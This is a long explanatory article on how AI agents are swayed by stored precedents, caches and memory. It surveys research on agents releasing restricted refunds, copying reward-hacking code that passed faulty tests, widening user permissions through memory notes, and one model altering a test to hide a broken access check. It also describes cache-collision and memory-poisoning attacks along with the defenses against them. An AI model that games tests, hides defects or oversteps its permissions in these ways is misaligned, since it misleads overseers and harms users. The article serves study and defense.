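Yao and colleagues detected no positive label effect for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol, and with the second set Sol moved slightly away from the labels. These models may have found the requests easier, since the requests were selected for being hard for DeepSeek. That can't be the whole explanation, because the facts of the same past cases moved Opus and Sol by up to about 40 points. An average near zero can also result from opposite shifts. With the second set, APPROVE labels raised Opus's approval rate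 for 11 requests and lowered it for 20.

Past cases made these models' decisions worse even though the models ignored the labels. When the keyword search supplied correctly labeled cases, Opus agreed with the annotators 19.7 points less often than with no cases, and Sol 15.4 points less often. The annotators' answers are an imperfect standard, because the annotators judged that the policy didn't directly settle 35 of the 40 requests they looked at. Still, a company that upgrades to a stronger model and adds carefully checked precedents to its prompt could get worse decisions than if it showed the model only the rule.

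### A correct decision can lead to a wrong one

In Yao and colleagues' tests, the past cases were records of somebody else's decisions. An agent working through a queue also sees its own earlier decisions, which can mislead it even when they are all correct. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies small models that run on a user's device and check requests from a larger model in the cloud. For each item in a queue, the small model can carry out the request (which the paper calls "releasing" the item), skip it or ask the user.

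Each queue had ten items, and the seventh was always restricted. In the refund queues, it was a refund above the agent's limit without a manager's approval. The researchers ran every queue in two versions that differed only in the third item. In one version, this was an ordinary small refund, and in the other it was a large refund that resembled the seventh item but had a named manager's approval, so releasing it was correct. Any difference in how the model treated the seventh item therefore came from the third.

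In all 13 models, the look-alike lowered the safe rate, the share of runs in which the model didn't release the restricted item. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning was the worst affected, falling from 94.5% to 47.1%. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 99.5% to 76.6%, and Qwen3.8-27B only from 100% to 98.9%. For Seed-OSS-36B, the drop was just four violations in 1,536 runs. These drops are on the high side because Tian and colleagues report each model at the setting where the effect was largest, but the effect reappeared in repeated tests on new queues.

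This failure, called correct-precedent generalization, is hard to trace afterwards because an auditor looking for a faulty step will find none before the violation.

To find the cause, the researchers edited the model's history. When they changed it to show that the model had skipped the look-alike instead of releasing it, and then reran the seventh item, the model became more likely to skip the seventh item too. The same edit to an ordinary item had only about a fifth of the effect. Writing each item's status next to it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested, more than restating the rule did. The models seem to repeat an earlier action on a similar-looking item without checking whether the reason for it still applies.

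Some of the models' own summaries repeat the mistake. After releasing one large refund with approval and one without, Qwen3.5-9B reported "2 large refunds over $200 that had manager approval". If an agent stored that summary in memory, a later run would retrieve a record that both refunds had been approved.

Repeating a request made a violation more likely. When Nemotron-3.5 received the same restricted item in ten fresh sessions, it released the item at least once 17.7% of the time without the look-alike in the queue and 74.7% of the time with it. A customer who resubmits a refused request could therefore get the item released without trying to trick the model.

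The models in these queues were small, had reasoning turned off, and had to infer the restriction from the items' records because the prompt didn't state it. None of these conditions explains the whole effect. In a simulated telecom service desk, Tian and colleagues turned reasoning on and added an explicit rule against lifting a line's suspension after its contract had ended. Nemotron-3.5 broke the rule in 237 of 384 runs after correctly lifting another suspension, compared with 18 of 384 after an ordinary change to an account.

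Their remedy is to train the small model on 768 queues that contain both a restricted item and a look-alike, in either order. Half of these are mirror versions in which the restricted item's restriction has also been lifted, so the same record requires opposite actions in different queues. A teacher model, Qwen3.8-27B, which is barely affected, works through each queue, and the small model learns to reproduce its replies at four points, including the look-alike and the restricted item. The training changes only an adapter, a small add-on to the model.

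All eleven models that received this training then had a safe rate of at least 99.9% on new queues of the same kinds. For most of them, the fix also worked on two kinds of task that were not in the training data, but not for Nemotron-Cascade-2 or Jais-3-7B. The pairing matters, because training without the look-alikes lowered granite-4.2-8B's safe rate from 81.8% to 42.1%.

An operator who rents a model from a provider usually can't train it this way, but can instead have the same model judge each release again in a fresh context, without its history. This removed most of the effect in six of seven models, though it required an extra model call for each release and led to more questions for the user.

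A correct release made these models more lenient, whereas correct approvals made DeepSeek stricter than it was with no past cases (40.0% compared with 51.5%). One likely reason for the difference is that these models had made the earlier decision themselves. When Tian and colleagues rewrote the history so that a third party had handled the look-alike, most of the effect disappeared in six of seven models. This explanation is tentative because the two studies also used different tasks, models and prompts.

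### Copying work that a check accepted

Other agents' decisions can be just as persuasive when the record marks them as successful. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, usually by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

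The agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, where an automatic check had marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. With GPT-5.6 Luna, which Vaid used for most of the experiments, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. With a single accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time, up from 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra 58% of the time, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

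Vaid then changed only the label on the cheat. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, a reviewer model read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat still cheated. A rejected entry still shows later agents how to pass the test, even though the method is no longer approved. A precedent marked as withdrawn may therefore continue to influence any agent that can still read it.

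Part of the effect comes from the incentive rather than the example. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Cheating was also the only way to pass the faulty test, which makes the setting unusual. A refund agent has no equivalent of that test, unless the shop scores it on something like customer ratings, which a wrong approval can raise.

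Vaid also tested whether cheating spreads without an accepted label. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbors, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When the agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

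An accepted cheat had more effect on later behavior when it stayed in the agent's context. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. An agent that retrieves old cases into each new prompt is closer to the single conversation, because it puts the example back into its context each time.

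Warnings worked much better when the cheat in the record had not been marked as accepted. After an honest teammate posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents still cheated if the recorded cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was marked as accepted.

### Precedent drift

In these experiments, one past case affects the next decision. If the agent stores that decision too, it can affect the one after that. In precedent drift, decisions gradually move away from the written rule because each is modeled on earlier ones.

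Suppose the shop lets its agent approve goodwill refunds of up to 50 euros, and the agent also approves any request no more than 10% above a precedent. It approves a refund of 55 euros and stores the decision as a precedent. The next customer asks for 60.50 euros, and the agent approves that too because it is 10% above the last approval. After n such steps, the limit is 50 × 1.1ⁿ euros, or about 130 euros after ten. If the agent always compares requests with the original 50 euros, it never approves more than 55.

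When an agent treats past refunds as precedents, the amounts it approves can rise gradually without any single approval looking strange next to the one before it. Retrieval by similarity makes this worse, because the closest match for an unusually large request is likely to be the largest refund the agent has already approved.

The limit moves only if the agent writes its decisions back to the store and uses them as references. A fixed collection of reviewed cases can bias decisions, but the bias doesn't grow from one decision to the next. The example also requires customers who keep asking for slightly more, and an agent that is influenced more by the earlier approval than by the weakness of the new request. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that some models would not be influenced this way. When shown stronger cases that had been correctly approved, DeepSeek approved fewer borderline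 requests than it did with no precedents, and Opus and Sol showed no tendency to follow labels.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three related kinds of drift in an agent's memory. In semantic drift, repeated summaries change a fact, so a user who likes mildly spicy food is eventually recorded as loving very spicy food. In procedural drift, an agent reinforces a poor or outdated way of doing a task. In goal drift, biases that build up in memory move the agent away from its instructions. Precedent drift is closest to goal drift, but it can happen even when the memory is accurate, as in the refund example, where each refund is recorded at its true amount.

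Permissions can widen in a similar way. A user grants permission for one purpose, and the agent gradually applies it to others without further approval. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, calls this the overextension of delegated authority.

Researchers have measured individual steps of this process. In Tian and colleagues' refund queues, a correct release had a larger effect on the handling of a restricted $2,400 refund when the two amounts were closer. Nemotron-3.5 released the restricted refund 3% of the time when no similar refund came before it, 10% after correctly releasing an approved refund of $210, 17% after one of $800, and 58% after one of $2,150. A chain of small increases would exploit this sensitivity. But in these tests, every earlier refund had a manager's approval, and the researchers didn't use the wrongly released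 refund as the next precedent.

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a permission widens when an agent writes it down. During a routine coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, a user tells the agent it doesn't need to keep asking for confirmation. The agent finishes the job and writes a note for future sessions. A judge model compared 599 such notes with the original instructions and rated 93.0% of them as broader, by an average of about two levels on a five-level scale. The scale runs from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect other people.

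The researchers then gave the agents simulated tasks with much higher stakes, such as changing the account for a large payment. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 almost always asked or checked first. With the notes, Sonnet acted without the necessary check in 66% to 81% of runs, depending on the type of task, and Opus in 35% to 58%. One note can therefore widen a permission more than many small steps would. With raw transcripts of the chores, the two models skipped the check in 10% to 60% of runs. Since a transcript records exactly what the user said, this shows that an agent can overgeneralize when it reads a memory as well as when it writes one.

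Liang and colleagues also found that correct work could lead to errors in later sessions. Agents correctly repaired outdated software tests and took notes on the procedure. They later encountered correct tests that had caught a broken safeguard, such as an access check that gave strangers administrator rights. When given its notes, Claude Sonnet 5 altered the test to hide the defect in 82% of runs, compared with 3% without memory. When given the raw transcripts instead, it did so in less than 1%. The researchers designed their permission scenarios to bring out harmful effects and tested mostly Claude models, so the rates don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

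There is much less evidence about what happens over hundreds of decisions. The earlier experiments on storing runs found that errors can feed back through an agent's memory, but they didn't track decisions moving step by step away from a written rule. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports large long-term changes, including a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6%. These figures come from a simulation of agent behavior whose assumptions determine much of the result, so they don't show that deployed agents drift this far or this fast.

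Lam and colleagues argue that regular comparison with an unchanging log limits drift. If each update adds an error of at most ε, then T updates can add up to T × ε. If the agent corrects its memory against the log every N updates, the error between corrections is at most about N × ε, however long the agent runs. In the refund example, an agent that returned to the written limit of 50 euros after every ten approvals could reach 130 euros before each reset. The argument assumes that each correction works, which is hard to ensure when the rule is vague. Lam and colleagues haven't yet tested their design.

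### The case for precedent

Despite these problems, showing an agent past decisions is useful because written rules often leave the difficult part undecided. For example, Airbnb's policy excludes "minor inconveniences", and a few decided cases explain that phrase better than a longer definition would. Precedents also help the shop treat similar customers alike.

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) presents a method for using precedents when a community's standards are hard to write down. The system first retrieves past cases that resemble the new one. A person or a language model then rules out any that differ in an important circumstance, which lawyers call distinguishing a case. Finally, the system derives its decision from the outcomes of the remaining cases, which serve as precedents.

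Chen and Zhang compared decisions based on precedents with decisions based on written guidelines. Some participants decided whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities, and others rated how toxic social media posts were from the viewpoint of two groups of people. For four of the five groups, precedents led to decisions that matched the group's own more often, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points when people applied them and 20.8 to 32.9 when a language model did. The exception was AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask others to judge their behavior. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators' tolerance of ambiguous posts may explain this.

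The human participants also made their own decisions after reviewing the past cases. In the four groups where the method helped, the researchers found no detectable improvement in these free decisions over those based on guidelines. The benefit came from making the selected precedents binding. That works only if the precedents are right, and here they were right by definition, because accuracy was measured against what the same group had decided. An agent's stored decisions are not right by definition, so if nobody has checked them, making them binding also commits the agent to any mistakes they contain.

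Yao and colleagues found that when all three labels matched the annotators' answer for the new request, DeepSeek agreed with the annotators 20.5 points more often than with no past cases. It agreed 18.6 points less often when the labels contradicted that answer.

Distinguishing cases is relevant to correct-precedent generalization. The look-alike refund had a manager's approval and the restricted one didn't, so a model that checked whether the earlier reason still applied should refuse the second. Telling a model to check may not be enough, though. When Tian and colleagues told models to check each item's status, this removed most of the effect in one experiment but not in another. Chen and Zhang's method makes the comparison a separate step, with one past case at a time, but they tested it on content moderation, not on queues of this kind.

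A general demand for consistency is riskier. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, gave 17 models short scenarios in which the agent had already taken three harmful actions, such as buying a leaked exam and studying from it. The model then chose between two safe next steps and two harmful ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never chose a harmful step under a neutral prompt. When the prompt included one more sentence requiring them to stay consistent with the strategy in the history, they chose a harmful step in 98% and 96% of scenarios, respectively. When the history was safe, no model given the same sentence chose a harmful step more than 8% of the time.

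These models had their reasoning turned off and were obeying an explicit instruction, so the test doesn't show that they would continue a harmful course unprompted. But an operator who wants to treat customers equally could easily write a similar instruction, which would make the agent consistent with whatever is in its record, including any mistakes.

Chen and Zhang see rules and cases as complements, and a shop's agent could use both. The agent can check a refund request directly against the 30-day limit or a refund ceiling, so past exceptions should never change either one. Precedent is more useful for deciding whether a hairline scratch counts as damage, provided that someone at the shop has reviewed the past cases and recorded the reason for each decision.

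## Planted entries and deliberate false matches

The errors described so far happen by accident, but attackers can also cause them on purpose. A poisoned entry is a stored decision or memory that someone planted or shaped to mislead later runs.

In a cache collision attack, the attacker sends the agent a request worded so that the cache will also match it to a different request from someone else. The cache stores the agent's answer and returns it when the other person makes their request. In memory poisoning, the attacker puts misleading text where the agent will read it, such as in a web page, email or attached file. The agent saves some of it to memory and later retrieves it as trusted experience.

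Anyone who can send a request can write to a shared cache, and anyone whose request matches can receive the entry. If each user has a separate cache, attackers can mislead only themselves. An attacker can poison an agent's memory without an account, by getting the agent to read a document. Separate memories confine the damage to one user but don't prevent it, because the victim's own agent writes the entry. A shop's refund agent would probably keep one memory for all customers so that it can learn from earlier cases. A file that one customer attaches could then influence everyone's refunds.

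### Choosing which requests collide

A semantic cache tolerates rewording so that it can match paraphrases, but this also leaves it open to collisions. When a wrong hit is accidental, the two requests usually look alike to a person too. But an attacker can search for text with an unrelated meaning that the embedding model places close to the victim's question. This search gets easier as the cache's matching gets looser.

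Zhang and colleagues, who proved the lower bound on wrong hits, also built an attack of this kind. Their attacker can send requests and observe the replies, but can't edit the cache or see its embedding model. They took 50 ordinary questions, planted an entry aimed at each, and then asked the questions. About 86% returned a planted entry. On caching services from AWS and Microsoft Azure, the figures were 81% and 88%. Keeping the embedding model secret helps only partly, because attacks prepared on one model still worked on another 50% to 87% of the time.

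In an agent's cache, a planted entry can be an action. In a test of a tool-using agent, 90.6% of requests hit the attacker's entry, and the share of correct answers fell from 87.0% to 3.2%. In a separate demonstration, a user asked a financial agent about market news, and the agent sold 5,000 shares because the question matched a planted entry containing the sell order.

These rates are for a case that favored the attacker, who knew the exact wording of the victim's question and shared a cache with the victim. A busy cache might also hold a legitimate answer to the same question, which would usually match more closely than the planted one. So 86% is roughly the chance that a prepared attack on a known question works, and is a poor guide to how many of a service's users an attacker could mislead.

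### Checking the start of the answer

An attacker controls the wording of a planted request but has less control over the model's answer. *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases a defense on this difference. When a request matches a stored entry, a model writes the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer, and the cache compares them with the first 20 of the stored answer. The cache returns the stored answer only if the two are similar enough. Otherwise, the full model answers the request.

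Liang and colleagues tested this defense against Zhang and colleagues' attack, using 500 planted requests. Among the requests that had produced the intended bad answer, 80% matched the victim's question without the defense and none did with it. The defense also reduced cache hits on harmless paraphrases from 100% to 93%, or to between 85% and 90% with other combinations of models. The check took 109 milliseconds in its basic form and 50 in its fastest. The researchers estimate that LaCache saves 73% to 97% as much computing as an ordinary cache.

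The check can't detect anything after the 20th token. When the answer started out correct and turned harmful later, 17% of attacks succeeded. LaCache also suits chatbots better than agents. A refund agent has to look up the order before it can write even the opening of a sound verdict, so a fresh opening would require much of the work the cache was supposed to save.

In *Similarity Is Not Validity*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared LaCache with other defenses, including their own. Some of them also helped design the collision attack. They observed that a planted request usually combines a version of the victim's question with extra text that produces the bad answer. Their defense therefore deletes parts of the stored request and checks whether the remaining text is closer to the new request than the full text was. If it is, and the deleted text seems to have shaped the stored answer,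 the defense rejects the match.

The tests used about 800 planted entries of each of three kinds, with every defense set to reject about 5% of valid matches. The table shows how often the victim would have received a poisoned answer.

| Defense | Collision attack | False answer attached to the victim's question | Victim's question reworded to mislead | Added time per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 80.2% | 30.0% | – |
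| Higher similarity threshold | 4.1% | 48.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Language model as judge | 0.0% | 23.6% | 6.4% | 4,440 ms |
| LaCache | 0.0% | 44.9% | 5.6% | 108.5 ms |
| Deletion check | 1.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% | 0.02 ms |

LaCache again stopped the collision attack completely, but raising the threshold alone stopped most of it too. LaCache did much worse against entries with a false answer attached. Liang and colleagues had tried similar attacks, and at most 14% of the planted entries got past their check. The difference is probably due to the kind of answer planted. Their planted answers included advertising, refusals and malicious content, which read nothing like the real answer, while the later team planted wrong facts. A sentence naming the wrong mountain as the tallest in the Alps is almost identical to the right one, and "refund approved" is similarly close to "refund refused".

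The deletion check needs no model call when a request arrives, but it stores an extra 11 to 104 kilobytes per entry. In a replay of cache traffic, the cache answered 92.6% of requests with the check, down from 100% without it. The check also needs the cache to keep the full text of each request, so it wouldn't work for an agent that stores only a keyword, as in Agentic Plan Caching.

Giving each user a separate cache prevents all three attacks from crossing between users. Zhang and colleagues point out that this lowers the hit rate and stores near-identical entries many times over, but they don't measure either effect. The refund agent's hit rate would fall sharply, because most customers write to a shop only occasionally and their own caches would rarely contain anything useful. A compromise is to share only answers that staff have reviewed, like those in one tier of Krites.

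### How planted text gets into memory

A collision attack needs a matching request, whereas memory poisoning needs the agent to save something. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways this happens:

- Text that the agent reads tells it to remember something.
- The agent's standing instructions tell it to save whatever seems useful.
- The agent condenses a long history into a summary and keeps it.
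- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable skill.

The MPBench benchmark has 3,240 test cases with misleading text in the material an agent handles during ordinary work. Researchers ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using GPT-OSS-120B. After each task, they checked whether the agent had stored the attacker's message. They then opened a new session with a related request and checked whether the stored entry affected the response. In the table, "later effect" is the share of stored entries that affected the later response.

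| Kind of planted text | OpenClaw, stored | OpenClaw, later effect | HERMES, stored | HERMES, later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction to remember | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Instruction that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Claim repeated until it seems important | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
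| False record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Task that becomes a saved skill | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% |

About 5% of attempts against OpenClaw and 43% of those against HERMES changed a later session, based on multiplying the two rates in each row and averaging the results. Since both agents used the same model, the difference must come from their design. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to. Saving less is therefore one of the simplest defenses, although it gives an agent less to learn from.

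Filters designed to catch hidden instructions were less useful. PromptArmor, the best of four, caught 67.7% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text. It caught 84.4% of attacks with recognizable signs, such as an explicit instruction, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. Adapting it to memory poisoning didn't help.

Dash and colleagues tested only one model, and they sometimes placed the misleading text directly in the prompt instead of having the agent find it. They also excluded memories shared by several users, where a single entry could do the most damage.

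### False records of success

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) shows how an attacker can exploit an agent that learns from its successes. The researchers gave a data-analysis agent a documentation file that led it to build a memory containing records of 110 past tasks. Of these records, 100 described sensible work. The other 10 recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a data check and recording it as passed, and were labeled safe and validated.

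The researchers then gave the agent 12 ordinary requests. It retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (48%) were planted, although planted records made up only 9% of the store. The agent combined the results of searches by wording and by meaning, so a planted record had two chances to appear. The store was shared, so planted records would keep appearing in later sessions, including other users', until someone removed them.

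The experiment measured what the agent retrieved, but the paper gives no figures for how often the agent then took the shortcuts. The experiment also used few requests, and they covered much the same topics as the planted records. Still, the earlier experiments on precedents make it plausible that many models would follow such records.

Storing only successful runs limited accidental errors in the earlier experiments, but it doesn't protect against planted entries if the agent relies on the record itself to determine whether a run succeeded. The shop would have to confirm the outcome from a source the attacker can't write to, such as its payment records.

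### One write can affect many sessions

If an agent has no memory, a malicious instruction in an email can affect only the session in which the agent reads it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the user wants invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice. An agent that saves the false preference might leak every invoice from then on, even if the email is deleted.

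MemoryDojo adds misleading text to one tool result and follows the agent through a series of later tasks. The test covered five memory systems, each used with the model GPT-5.6 Luna. Four systems stored some version of the text in at least 97% of runs, but retrieval varied widely. A-MEM retrieved the text in 90% of later tasks, while Graphiti did so in 33%.

With A-MEM, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 25% of the sessions where it first read the attacker's text and in 21% of the tasks that followed. At that rate, one write to memory leads to about two harmful actions over the next ten tasks. With the other systems, the attack succeeded in 8% to 20% of later tasks.

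After the researchers refined the text for each system, the range rose to between 9% and 46%. With Graphiti, the refined text worked in 4% of first sessions, but it affected at least one later task in 30% of runs. A security test covering only the first session would have missed most of those attacks.

The agents also copied the planted text into new memories. When the text was unrefined, 18% to 40% of the retrievals that contained it included at least one copy, depending on the system. After refinement, the range rose to 37% to 63%. Deleting the first entry would leave these copies in place, as with the accidental errors described earlier.

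Yang and colleagues found that an agent's memory was harder to poison when it already held about 50 ordinary conversations, because the planted text was one entry among many. The agent then acted on the planted text in at most 5% of later tasks, and never with the system Letta. But with another system, Memora, the text still affected at least one later task in 45% of runs. Agents are therefore probably most vulnerable soon after setup. The researchers didn't test any defenses.

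### Separate memories and shared experience

According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), consumer assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude already keep users' memories separate by tying each memory to an account. Mem0, a memory system for developers, stores all users' memories in one database and filters each search by user. This takes few resources, but the memories stay separate only if every search applies the right filter.

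The larger drawback is that an agent can't use one person's case to help another. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes that agents share experiences between users but keep each user's preferences separate. It also calls for consent and safeguards against unintended sharing. This would help with privacy, but the attacker in *MemoryGraft* plants shared experiences, so they would need separate checks.

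### Checks at writing can't recognize a lie

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested a simple form of memory poisoning on a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, Karunanidhi added three false statements to memory. Each was an ordinary sentence, such as one giving the wrong number of music playlists, and contained no hidden instructions. The false statements made up 1.2% of the stored material, but the share of correct answers fell from 85% to 30%.

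The memory system, Aegis, screens everything before storing it. Its screening rejected none of the 360 false statements, though in a separate test it caught 83% of the malicious instructions hidden in tool results. The statements' only flaw was that they were false, which a filter could detect only if it already had the correct answers.

A system can record where each entry came from instead of judging its content. Aegis gives the user's own conversations a trust score of 0.7 and outside text a score of 0. It ranks memories mainly by w × similarity + v × trust, where w and v are weights that the operator sets. An outside entry can therefore outrank one of the user's if its similarity is higher by more than 0.7 × v / w.

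With the default weights, w = 0.60 and v = 0.15, that margin is 0.175. The false statements resembled the questions so closely that they had an advantage of 0.32, so the trust scores made no detectable difference. Changing the weights to 0.45 and 0.35 raised the margin to 0.54 and the share of correct answers to 47.5%. But the new weights also excluded true information from outside. When Karunanidhi planted nothing and labeled the correct evidence as outside text, the share of correct answers fell from 86% to 4%.

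That would be a serious problem for refunds, because the customer's message and photos come from outside and are also the main evidence. Karunanidhi, whose company makes Aegis, suggests limiting how much of the retrieved material can come from untrusted sources instead of lowering the score of untrusted material. This seems sensible, but nobody has tested it in Aegis yet.

Labels can also get lost when an agent summarizes an untrusted web page in a note that then looks like its own work, as *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes. To prevent this, *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) sets an entry's trust to the lower of two scores, one for its source and one for its content, and applies the same limit to anything the agent derives from it. A confident tone therefore can't raise an entry's trust above its source's score.

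Srivastava and He suggest that an agent should sign each record after completing a task successfully and ignore any record without a valid signature. They haven't tested this. Signing should stop an attacker from importing invented experiences, but it would do less against an attack that leads the agent itself to write and sign a misleading record.

### Checks at reading lose some good memories

An agent can also check memories when it retrieves them, which gives it another chance to catch an entry that it missed when writing. *SMSR* (2026) argues that no fixed, content-only filter can guarantee protection against every attacker, because some fluent text will always pass. It concludes that systems need to record an entry's origin when they write it. This is a worst-case argument, so a content filter could still stop many real attacks.

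In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured how both kinds of check affect an agent when nobody is attacking it. In five long conversations, a model that screened each message before storage added 1.5% to the agent's token use and blocked 0.4% of messages. A model that screened memories at retrieval added 3.0% and dropped 2.2% of them, so 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory. Reviewers found good reason for only two of 50 sampled drops.

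The check at reading probably made more mistakes because it saw only a short extract, without the question or the original message. It also judged a memory again each time the agent retrieved it, so one mistaken verdict could affect several questions. Neither check detectably lowered accuracy, though the study couldn't rule out a loss of about 2.6 percentage points from the check at reading. Bhowmik didn't test whether either check stops attacks.

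Bhowmik suggests giving the read-time check both the question and the message each memory came from. This would use more tokens, and the agent would have to keep a link from every memory to its source.

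## Expiry dates and signals that something has changed

An entry can also become wrong when nobody tampers with it. Suppose the shop cuts its refund window for damaged goods from 30 days to 14. An approval the agent stored last month for a kettle reported after 20 days was right then but is wrong now. Invalidation means marking such an entry as unusable until someone checks it or the agent decides again. An operator can let entries expire after a fixed time, clear them when a particular event happens, retire them once there is evidence that they fail, or put version numbers in the key so that old entries stop matching.

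### Time to live

A time to live is a fixed period after which a cached entry expires. It requires only a clock, so an operator can use it without knowing what the entry depends on. The coding-agent cache in *Local-Splitter* (2026), for example, uses a short time to live and a separate cache for each workspace, because answers about code go out of date as people edit it.

But a time to live doesn't account for changes that happen before it runs out. If entries last 30 days and the agent stored an approval the day before the shop changed its policy, the agent will keep using that entry to approve late refunds for 29 days after the change.

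How often an agent uses an outdated entry depends on how quickly the underlying fact changes. Suppose the agent renews an entry every L days, requests arrive evenly, and the fact changes at random, λ times a day on average. The share of requests that get an outdated entry is 1 − (1 − e^(−λL)) / (λL), which is close to λL / 2 when λL is small. If a price changes every 70 days on average and the entry lasts 7 days, λL is 0.1 and about 5% of requests get an old price. If contract terms change every three years on average and the entry lasts 30 days, about 1.4% of requests get old terms. AWS's *AGENTPERF03-BP04 Establish efficient agent caching and data access patterns* recommends matching each expiry period to how fast the data changes, and lists using a single period for everything as a common mistake.

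In *Tool Cache Agent*, an anonymous conference submission, a language model makes this choice. It reads each tool's description and labels the tool READ if it looks something up or WRITE if it changes something. It then labels the results of each READ tool as STATIC (no expiry), TRANSIENT (kept for a limited time) or NONE (never cached). In one test, the possible periods were an hour, ten minutes and one minute, and three tools that searched Wikipedia all started with an hour. When the agent stopped reusing one tool's results, the planner cut that tool's period to ten minutes and then to one. This freed memory, but Wikipedia wasn't changing any faster, so a short time to live doesn't always mean that the data is volatile.

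Expiry also does little to correct bad judgments. When an entry expires, the agent asks the same model the same question, and the model may well repeat its mistake, as GPT-5.5 often did in the mortgage tests.

### Refresh schedules matter more than the age of the cache

*ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) tested whether an old cache gives more outdated answers than a new one, using a simulated company that manages software licenses. A program played out the company's activity day by day and logged every change. An agent then answered 180 questions, such as which department spends the most, partly from cached copies of the data. The researchers counted an answer as a freshness error if it was wrong when the agent gave it but would have been right when the system last refreshed the data behind it.

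The system refreshed each kind of data on its own schedule. With caches built 1, 14 and 28 days before the questions, it made 7, 4 and 4 freshness errors, respectively. Without refreshing, the one-day-old cache produced 7 errors and the 28-day-old cache produced 45, and overall accuracy at 28 days fell from 65.0% to 36.7%. The table breaks down the errors for the 28-day-old cache.

| Cached data | Time to live | Errors with refresh | Errors without refresh |
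|---|---|---|---|
| User status | 1 day | 0 | 15 |
| License assignments | 1 day | 0 | 10 |
| Prices | 7 days | 4 | 20 |
| Contract terms | 30 days | 0 | 0 |

If the system renews user status every day, that data is about a day old at most, whether someone built the cache yesterday or four weeks ago. The time since each entry's last refresh still matters. Contract terms were 29 days old in both settings and caused no errors at that cache age, because contracts rarely changed. Singh and colleagues conclude that exposure depends on the time to live multiplied by the rate of change, as in the formula above.

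They also found that a count of expired entries can mislead anyone monitoring such a system. The count was zero both with refresh on, because the system renewed everything in time, and with refresh off, because it never checked for expiry. They recommend logging when the system last refreshed each entry.

The experiment used one model and synthetic data, and the error counts with refresh on are small, though the gap between 4 and 45 is far too large to be due to chance. A more important limitation is that the system cached data rather than decisions. Renewing a price takes one database query, while renewing a refund decision requires running the agent again. Operators will therefore be tempted to let decisions expire later than data, even when the decisions depend on that data.

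### Putting the policy and the model in the key

The shop can avoid waiting for entries to expire by including the policy version in the cache key. Monday's approval is then stored under "cracked kettle, returns policy 6". After the policy changes, the key for Thursday's request is "cracked kettle, returns policy 7". The cache has no entry under that key, so the request goes to the model, which applies the 14-day limit.

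Without the version, the correction reaches only some customers. The shop rewrites the rule in the agent's prompt, tests a few new requests, and sees the right answers. But customers whose requests match an old cache entry still get the 30-day verdict, because the agent reuses it without consulting the prompt.

A model upgrade can fail in the same way. Suppose the old model often overlooked the rule that excludes clearance items, and the shop switches to one that applies it properly. Unless the cache key includes the model version, every request that matches a stored entry still gets the old model's judgment. The most common requests are the most likely to have stored entries, so the upgrade affects them least.

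A semantic cache has to compare versions exactly and keep them out of the text it compares by meaning, because an embedding model represents "returns policy 6" and "returns policy 7" almost identically.

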